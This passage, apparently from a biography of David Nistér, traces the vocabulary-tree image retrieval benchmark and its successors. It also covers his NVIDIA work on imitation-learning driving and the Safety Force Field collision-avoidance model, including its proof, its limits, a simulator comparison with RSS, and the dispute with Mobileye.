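The benchmark, which researchers used to compare methods, outlasted the tree. For *Scaling Object Recognition* in 2009, Aly, Welinder and colleagues built their vocabularies with approximate k-means but took 388 of their test pictures from the Kentucky photographs of CDs. Researchers still call the score out of four the N-S score, after Nistér and Stewénius. The two warned on their page for the images, which a Chinese blog copied as *Ukbench图像数据集*, that CD covers are much easier than flowers, so results on different subsets are not comparable. They also declared all tests on the first release invalid because it contained one subset twice.

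### The patent and the prizes

Nistér and Stewénius filed a provisional patent application in November 2005, seven months before the conference. The US patent office granted the patent, *Scalable Object Recognition Using Hierarchical Quantization with a Vocabulary Tree* (Nistér and Stewénius, 2010), on 25 May 2010. It belongs to the University of Kentucky Research Foundation. Researchers could still study the method, and Uriza, Gómez-Fernández and Rais later published their own implementation in *Efficient Large-scale Image Search with a Vocabulary Tree*.

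The paper was one of two winners of the Longuet-Higgins Prize in 2016. TCPAMI, a committee of the engineering association IEEE, gives the prize each year to influential papers from the CVPR conference of ten years before (TCPAMI, *Longuet-Higgins Prize*). Philbin and colleagues won it in 2017 for the rival method. Also in 2017, Sivic and Zisserman received the corresponding award from another conference, ICCV, for their 2003 paper (TCPAMI, *ICCV Helmholtz Prize*).

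### Learned image retrieval

By the time of the prize, neural networks were replacing visual words. A network can turn a whole image into one list of numbers, and the software ranks the database images by how closely their lists point in the same direction as the query's. This requires no vocabulary or inverted file. Zheng and colleagues reported 3.84 out of 4 on the Kentucky benchmark for a network trained on photographs of landmarks. They gave 2.85 for the vocabulary tree, well below the 3.29 that Nistér and Stewénius had obtained with their best settings, but the network clearly beat both figures. With scores so near the maximum, the benchmark could no longer separate good systems from better ones.

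*ILIAS* (Kordopatis-Zilos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) introduced a far harder test, with 4,715 pictures of 1,000 objects hidden among about 100 million Flickr photographs. It also solved the ground-truth problem that Nistér and Stewénius had met with their films. The Flickr photographs date from 2014 or earlier and every object is newer, so none of them can be an unlabelled match. According to the paper, the Kentucky set does contain unlabelled matches. The best network scored 31.3% in mean average precision, and some standard networks from ten years earlier scored only 1.3%. The tests did not include a vocabulary tree, and these percentages are not comparable with the 90.6% from 2006.

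Local descriptors still helped as a second step. Using them to reorder the 1,000 best results from one strong network raised the score from 28.9% to 35.6%. Even a perfect reordering would have reached only 56.0%, because the first search had missed many of the right images. Nistér and Stewénius had concentrated on that first search for much the same reason.

Newer networks have improved it further. *DINOv3* (2025) reports a gain of 10.8 percentage points over its predecessor on artworks from the Metropolitan Museum, and 7.6 points on matching modern street views of Amsterdam with archive photographs. *Indexing Multimodal Language Models for Large-scale Image Retrieval* (2026) uses models that process both text and images for the task and tests them mainly on ILIAS. SIFT, the descriptor that the vocabulary tree sorted into words, is still in use. *Which Dwarf Is This?* (November 2026), a study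 of how to tell near-identical bronze statues apart, included it among the methods for checking a neural network's candidate matches.

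## Work at NVIDIA and the Safety Force Field

Nistér's patents at NVIDIA cover making maps and locating a vehicle on them, visual odometry, and testing perception software, the part of a self-driving system that interprets sensor data. It is hard to tell from the patents and his papers there what he did himself. *Systems and Methods for Safe and Reliable Autonomous Vehicles* (Ditty, Chan and colleagues, 2019) lists fifteen inventors alphabetically, so the order does not show how much each contributed. Nistér is the eighth of nine authors on *PredictionNet* (2022), which describes a network that predicts how surrounding traffic will move, and the eighth of twelve on a 2024 paper about learning to drive by imitation.

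*Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Popov, Degirmenci and colleagues, 2024) describes a driving network trained on recordings of expert driving. Good drivers rarely make mistakes, so these recordings contain few examples of how to recover from one. A network that drifts slightly off course soon encounters situations it has never seen, and its errors grow, a problem called covariate shift. To address this, the team used a world model, a second network that predicts how a situation will change after a given action. During training, the driving network acts inside these predictions, ends up in situations missing from the recordings, and learns to get back to familiar ones.

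They tested the system in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, in a town and weather it had not been trained on. It scored 70.0 for driving after about a fifth as many training episodes as MILE, a similar earlier method that scored 61.1. In another town, the full system completed 80% of its routes without a crash, while a version trained without the world model completed 30%. They reported that the car also recovered well from delayed controls in NVIDIA's own, more realistic simulator, but gave no scores for it.

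There is no proof of how a learned driver of this kind will handle the next situation. With the Safety Force Field (SFF), other software or a person drives, and SFF checks each action against a rule before the car carries it out.

### Safety procedures and claimed sets

Nistér published SFF in March 2019 with Hon-Leung Lee, Julia Ng and Yizhou Wang, and it is the fullest public statement of his view of vehicle safety. *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (Nistér, Lee and colleagues, 2019) starts with a car driving towards a wall. The car may keep going as long as it brakes in time. Its safety procedure is the fallback action it must always have time to carry out. For a car, this usually means braking firmly to a stop while holding its lane or steering angle. For an inattentive pedestrian, it can mean running in any direction as fast as possible.

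The procedure sets a minimum rate of braking, and physics sets a maximum. The car could brake at any rate between the two, so it could be in a range of places at each moment until it stops. That region of space and time is its claimed set. A wall also has a claimed set, which stays in the same place. If two claimed sets overlap, the two road users might collide even if both carry out their safety procedures.

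The safety potential is a number that measures the overlap. It is zero when the sets are well apart and positive when they overlap. The designer has some freedom in defining it. One option is to take the time from the first overlap until each vehicle would have stopped, and add the two times.

The core rule is that each road user must do at least as much to reduce the safety potential as its safety procedure would. The following two examples use invented numbers and assume constant braking.

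Suppose two cars approach each other in one lane at 20 m/s (72 km/h), and each has a safety procedure of braking at 5 m/s². The stopping distance is v²/2a, or 400/10 = 40 m for each car. Neither has to act until they are 80 m apart, when their claimed sets touch and both must brake. If they start braking only 60 m apart, they meet after two seconds, each still moving at 10 m/s and needing two more seconds to stop. By the definition above, the safety potential is then four seconds.

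Suppose one car follows another, both at 20 m/s. The follower's procedure is again to brake at 5 m/s², but the leader can brake at up to 8 m/s². The leader could stop in 25 m and the follower needs 40 m, so the gap must be at least 15 m, plus another 10 m if the follower takes half a second to react. Nistér and his co-authors leave the allowance for this delay to each vehicle's designers, because the rule concerns when a car brakes, and a slow system has to send the command earlier. Their patent application, *Safety Procedure Analysis for Obstacle Avoidance in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nister, Lee and colleagues, 2019), includes a version that adds the expected delay to the current time before computing the claimed sets.

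In the second illustration only the follower has to act, and SFF needs no special rule for this. The software compares each possible combination of steering and braking with the safety procedure to see which would reduce the overlap more. The leader may keep its speed because this widens the gap, but the follower may not because this would narrow it. When one car cuts in too closely, the same calculation stops it from steering further in but lets it accelerate, while the car behind may brake and swerve away. A sample program from NVIDIA charts steering against acceleration, with safe combinations in green and unsafe ones in red.

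### The proof

The argument begins with the fact that a car's claimed set never grows while the car carries out its safety procedure. The car is braking somewhere between the minimum and the maximum, so when the software recomputes the set a moment later, every place the car could still reach lies inside the region it had already claimed. The set's overlap with anyone else's therefore cannot grow either.

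However, both cars are moving at once, so the safety potential ρ depends on two states, x₁ and x₂, which contain each car's position, direction and speed. The chain rule of calculus splits the change in ρ into two parts:

dρ/dt = ∂ρ/∂x₁ · dx₁/dt + ∂ρ/∂x₂ · dx₂/dt

Each car controls only its own term in the sum. The safety procedure makes that term zero or negative, and the rule requires any other action to make it at least as low. If both cars follow the rule, the sum cannot be positive, so a potential that starts at zero stays at zero. The claimed sets therefore never overlap, and since each set includes the car's present position, the cars never touch.

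The argument extends to heavy traffic because a car's safety procedure does not increase its overlap with any other road user, so the procedure remains an allowed action no matter how many cars surround it. The method takes its name from the gradient of the potential, ∂ρ/∂x, by analogy with a physical force. Nistér and colleagues outline the proof and refer readers to a separate NVIDIA paper for the full mathematics.

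The proof also holds only if the claimed sets don't overlap at the start. If a car pulls out of a side street so late that they already overlap, the rule stops the situation from getting worse but may not prevent a crash.

### The limits of the guarantee

In *DRIVE Labs*, Ng writes that the result holds if every road user complies with SFF and if perception and control stay within their design margins. The first condition does not hold on public roads. Nistér and his co-authors acknowledge that no system can guarantee safety regardless of what other road users do, since a car in the middle of a queue has nowhere to go if the car ahead brakes and the car behind accelerates. They promise only that a car with SFF will not contribute to an unsafe situation.

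Nistér went further in the announcement of March 2019, where NVIDIA quoted him as saying that cars with SFF would, "like magnets that repel each other, keep themselves out of harm's way". That is more than the proof supports for a single car in ordinary traffic. He also said that removing human error would prevent the vast majority of collisions, which is a claim about replacing human drivers and does not follow from SFF. Nearly the same sentence appears without his name in NVIDIA's current *Autonomous Vehicles Safety Report*, so the wording may be the company's more than his.

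The second condition concerns margins, which small errors can eliminate. In the car-following example, a wet road that limits the follower's braking to 4 m/s² lengthens its stopping distance to 50 m, making the 15 m gap 10 m too short. If the leader hits a stationary lorry and stops instantly, a follower 15 m behind that brakes at 5 m/s² will hit the leader at almost 16 m/s.

Nistér and his co-authors treat uncertain measurements and outright perception errors differently. The software handles uncertainty with confidence intervals. If an obstacle is probably between 48 and 52 m away, the calculation uses 48 m, along with the obstacle's highest likely speed towards the car. For outright errors, such as missing a cyclist, they propose using at least three separate perception systems. SFF computes the allowed actions from each system's output and accepts those that appear in a majority of the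 results.

A majority vote works well if the systems fail independently. If each of the three is wrong once in a hundred cases, at least two are wrong together in about three cases in ten thousand. But fog or an unusual object might cause all three to fail at once, and then the vote gives no protection. The paper doesn't give figures for how often this happens, which is probably the weakest point in applying the theorem to a real car.

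Road users hidden from the sensors are a further difficulty. The software assumes that someone may be moving at a reasonable speed behind a parked van or a blind corner, and its developers have to decide what that speed is. If they set it too low, the car may not be able to stop in time for someone who emerges faster, but setting it too high will make the car drive very slowly past every parked vehicle.

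SFF also leaves right of way to another layer of the software. A car may enter a junction and stop there, blocking crossing traffic, without breaking the rule, because standing still is always allowed. A car with a green light must still brake for a cyclist who has run a red one. Nistér and his co-authors deliberately separated collision avoidance from right of way. If collision avoidance depended on reading traffic lights, road signs and local laws correctly, a mistake about any of them could cause a crash, and engineers would have to validate everything together.

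### SFF in cars and simulators

In NVIDIA's design, SFF supervises the main driving system. According to Ng, when SFF rejects an action, it chooses the replacement that least disturbs the original plan while being at least as safe as the safety procedure. The replacement can include steering onto a clear hard shoulder when braking alone would not be enough.

NVIDIA said in 2019 that it had validated SFF with real-world data and in simulation, including situations too dangerous to stage on a road, but the announcement gave no results. Researchers outside the company could not easily check the claim because the source code was not public. Suk, Kim and colleagues (2022) therefore built their own version at Yonsei University in South Korea, which they describe in *Rationale-aware Autonomous Driving Policy utilizing Safety Force Field implemented on CARLA Simulator*.

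Their version differs from NVIDIA's in two ways. They trained a neural network to predict the claimed sets, whereas NVIDIA computes them from a defined safety procedure. They also used the safety potential to control the car's speed continuously, because they expected a separate supervisor to intervene abruptly whenever the main system performed poorly. *Efficient Safety Aware Path Selection and Planning for Autonomous Machine Applications* (Ng, Nister and colleagues, 2021) had already described a related idea, weighting possible paths by their safety before the car chooses one.

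The Yonsei team put their car in a small simulated town with 50 others, some of which ignored traffic lights or changed lanes without looking. Each run lasted 5,000 time steps or until the car was in a collision. The table compares their car with one using Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), Mobileye's rival model. Each figure is an average of 50 runs.

| Aggression of other cars | Arrivals, RSS | Arrivals, SFF | Steps without accident, RSS | Steps without accident, SFF |
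|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 1.40 | 2,115 | 2,495 |
| Low | 0.40 | 1.36 | 2,427 | 2,287 |
| Intermediate | 0.26 | 1.24 | 2,173 | 2,050 |
| High | 0.44 | 1.00 | 2,594 | 1,886 |

The SFF car reached more destinations than the RSS car at every level of traffic aggressiveness, but it went longer without an accident only when the other cars behaved well. In very aggressive traffic, the RSS car went 38% longer without an accident. This may be partly because it drove less, since it reached fewer than half as many destinations as the SFF car.

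Suk and colleagues conclude that their policy is competitive with RSS on safety. But the averages mean that, for both methods, at least half the runs in every row ended in a collision. A car can therefore use SFF's concepts and still crash often. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which doesn't cover learned claimed sets or traffic that doesn't follow SFF. The experiment provides little evidence about how well NVIDIA's own software works.

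### The dispute with Mobileye

Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems then owned by Intel, had published RSS nineteen months before SFF. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua set it out in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) as a mathematical version of the legal duty of care. RSS defines safe distances lengthways and sideways. When a car has neither, it must make a "proper response", such as braking.

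A week after NVIDIA's announcement, Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, called SFF "a close replica" of RSS in *Innovation Requires Originality* (2019). He said that NVIDIA had approached Mobileye in 2018 about working together on safety, then backed out. He matched RSS's proper response to SFF's safety procedure, its danger threshold to SFF's "critical moment", and its response time to SFF's "reaction time". Both models also covered hidden road users and assumed limits on how hard others would brake.

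The two papers do overlap. Both begin by ruling out absolute safety and illustrate the point with a car surrounded by traffic on a highway. Nistér and his co-authors cite only NVIDIA's own mathematical paper, not RSS. Some of the similarities are weaker evidence. For example, both models include the principle that right of way is given, not taken, but this is a common saying in driving lessons.

NVIDIA's case rests partly on dates. The 2019 paper dates the underlying mathematics to 2017, although the company itself supplied that date for its own document. The patent application gives a firmer date because it claims priority from a provisional filing of 2 February 2018. NVIDIA probably had at least the core of the method by then. The filing makes it less likely that NVIDIA got the idea from the 2018 talks, but does not rule it out, because Mobileye gives no month for the talks. The dates also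 do not rule out influence from the RSS paper, which had been public since August 2017.

The mathematics offers a better defence. Nistér and his co-authors argue that a model with separate limits for the two directions cannot let a car push diagonally into a congested lane, because partway through the move the car is too close to the car behind both lengthways and sideways. SFF treats space and time together, so it can allow the move. At 2 m/s, a car braking at 5 m/s² stops in 40 cm, so its claimed set extends very little beyond the car. The 2019 paper does not name RSS here, but RSS fits the description. A similar criticism of automatic emergency braking and blind-spot monitoring appears in the patent application. Ng acknowledges that the joint calculation requires more computing power, which is less of a drawback for NVIDIA because it sells the processors.

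Shashua also complained that NVIDIA had not specified the safety procedure, and that nobody could implement or judge the model without it. The complaint was partly fair, since the 2019 introduction describes several ways to steer while stopping but gives no braking figures. NVIDIA's *Safety Force Field Interface*, part of the documentation for its DriveWorks software, is more specific about steering. The car can hold its current steering angle, go straight, or line up with the road.

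NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, replied the next day at a conference in Tel Aviv. *Nvidia and Mobileye Have the Same Goal, Different Approaches, Says Nvidia CEO* (Baumer, 2019) quotes him as saying that Shashua "is wrong in this matter". Huang said that both companies used mathematics to avoid accidents but that their methods differed. Baumer reports no answer from him about the talks in 2018. On the available evidence, SFF is a different mathematical treatment of several ideas first published as part of RSS. Both "replica" and "first-of-its-kind", NVIDIA's description of SFF as quoted by Shashua, are too strong.

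### Halos

NVIDIA now presents its vehicle safety work under another name, Halos, which it announced in March 2025. Halos combines the company's chips, software, simulation tools and safety research with a laboratory that inspects partners' systems. In June 2026 NVIDIA extended Halos to robots.

The main text of the *Autonomous Vehicles Safety Report* does not name SFF, but says Halos includes "an advanced algorithmic safety layer". A product brief from NVIDIA (2025) lists a "Diverse Algorithmic Architecture" among the components. The summary of Halos in NVIDIA's *Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Safety* (2025), a web page updated in June 2026, mentions hardware, software, tools and models but no individual method. NVIDIA seems to have stopped using the SFF name in its main descriptions of vehicle safety. The safety layer may still contain SFF's code or some of its ideas, but these descriptions are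 too general to show whether it does.
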